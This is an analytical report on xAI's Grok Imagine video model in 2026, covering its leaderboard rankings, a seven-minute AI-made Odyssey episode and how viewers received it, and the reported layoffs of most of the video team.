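Blind votes are again the best outside evidence. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked version 1.5 fourth among models that animate a picture and add sound, with 1,111 points. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191, followed by MiniMax H3 with 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash with 1,182. The 80-point gap means voters should prefer Seedance's clip to version 1.5's about 61% of the time. This ranking is more relevant to xAI's claims about audio than the silent comparisons of version 1.0 because it covers clips with sound, but it doesn't score the sound and picture separately.

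By 1 December, version 1.5 was 11th of 51 models in Arena's image-to-video ranking, with 1,453 points. The leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, had 1,510, so it should win about 58% of votes against version 1.5. MiniMax H3, which Arena lists as the best open model, was third with 1,495.

Version 1.5 was still a clear improvement on its predecessor. In February, version 1.0 had 1,402 points in the same ranking, 51 fewer than version 1.5 had in December. If the scale stayed roughly constant, voters should prefer the newer model about 57% of the time. But other companies improved faster, and the highest score rose by about 108 points over those ten months, roughly twice the rise in xAI's best score.

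Arena tested version 1.5 at 720p, so the December ranking may not reflect the 1080p option. Voters also saw only one clip at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a character kept the same face and voice across several scenes, which references were supposed to ensure.

### The seven-minute *Odyssey*

In July, Musk promised something much harder, a full-length, "historically accurate" film of Homer's *Odyssey* by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film*, reported that the promise followed several angry posts about Nolan's version, which Musk considered too "woke". xAI had already shown an *Odyssey* trailer in June, a separate project that it said David Thompson had made entirely with version 1.5.

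On 23 October Grok Imagine's account on X posted a seven-minute film as the first episode of a series. EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) reported that the credits named the director Dev Walker and Wonder Studios. Walker specialises in AI films, and Wonder Studios is a production company founded in 2025 that has raised more than $15 million.

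People therefore did a substantial part of the work. Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* ("Grok unveils the first seven minutes of its Odyssey"), wrote that Walker and the studio had edited the film from Grok Imagine footage and that the tool made 15-second clips. The seven minutes needed at least 28 clips, and probably many more, since most shots are shorter than 15 seconds and editors normally discard some material.

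It isn't known how many attempts the team threw away, how much it corrected by hand, or whether it used other programs for the voices and music. The account on X offered a walkthrough of how the film was made if viewers wanted one. Without those details, the film, like the 50-second android film made with version 1.0, is weak evidence of what the model can do by itself.

Many viewers were unimpressed. Quiroz-Gutierrez described ridicule of the abrupt transitions, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue. One viewer thought the hard cuts showed where one prompt ended and the next began. Others called the film a good step forward for AI video. These replies were selected from X, where many people were also arguing about Musk and Nolan, so they are weak evidence of what typical viewers thought. But the complaint about cuts fits how the tool works, because a film made from separate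 short clips needs a cut or another transition at each join.

The episode was also far shorter than Musk had promised. If a full-length film lasts 90 minutes, the team would have needed to make about 12 more episodes of the same length in the remaining ten weeks of the year. The announcement didn't give the total number of episodes. Neither xAI nor Wonder Studios responded to Fortune's request for comment.

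### The layoffs

About three weeks later, xAI dismissed most of the people who worked on the product. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* cited people familiar with the situation, who said the company had laid off around 60 Grok Imagine staff within a week. Several other outlets soon carried the same figure, including the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), which published *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* ("SpaceX reportedly cuts about 60 Grok Imagine video staff, leaving only a few to maintain the product") on 13 November. TMTPost was passing on an existing report, so its article isn't independent confirmation.

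According to 钛媒体, a few employees stayed to keep Grok Imagine running, and xAI was moving its resources to AI coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. The site's sources were unnamed, and it quoted no response from xAI.

Computing power may be another reason. On 26 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting out AI computing power while Musk sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. Musk had also warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

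If other companies will pay billions to rent those chips, each experiment on a new video model costs xAI a lot in lost rent, even when it owns the hardware. Ethan He's team had relied on running many such experiments. Dismissing the team would free the chips it used for research, although xAI still needs others to make clips for users. This fits the reported shift in priorities, but it doesn't prove that rental income caused the layoffs.

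The poor reception of *The Odyssey*, the lawsuits over sexualised images and the model's falling rank could also have contributed to the decision, but no reported statement from the company links any of them to it.

xAI had lost some of the product's builders before November. Zeeshan Patel, the first person hired for the video team, had left, and so had Ethan He, who told Latent Space that a company's priorities "can change very fast" and that this was also true of xAI. Ethan He wanted to do research on language models that wasn't possible there. In March Musk had been promising to invest more in video, and less than eight months later most of the team was gone.

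Grok Imagine remained open to users after the layoffs, and its Spicy mode was still available to paying subscribers in late October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In early August, xAI released the newest part of the product, a still-image model called Imagine Image 2.0. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reported more precise editing, automatic resizing and better lettering. IT之家's *全球第二：马斯克SpaceXAI推出Imagine Image 2.0* (2026) ("Second in the world: Musk's SpaceXAI launches Imagine Image 2.0") reported that the model ranked second on Arena for both generating and editing images, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

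Version 1.5, with its July additions, appears to be xAI's latest video model. In late October, Quiroz-Gutierrez described the July update as the most recent, and on 1 December no newer xAI model ranked above version 1.5 on Arena. A small staff can keep an existing model running and fix faults in the apps, but training a competitive successor would take new data, captions and many experiments, and xAI has dismissed most of the people who did that work.
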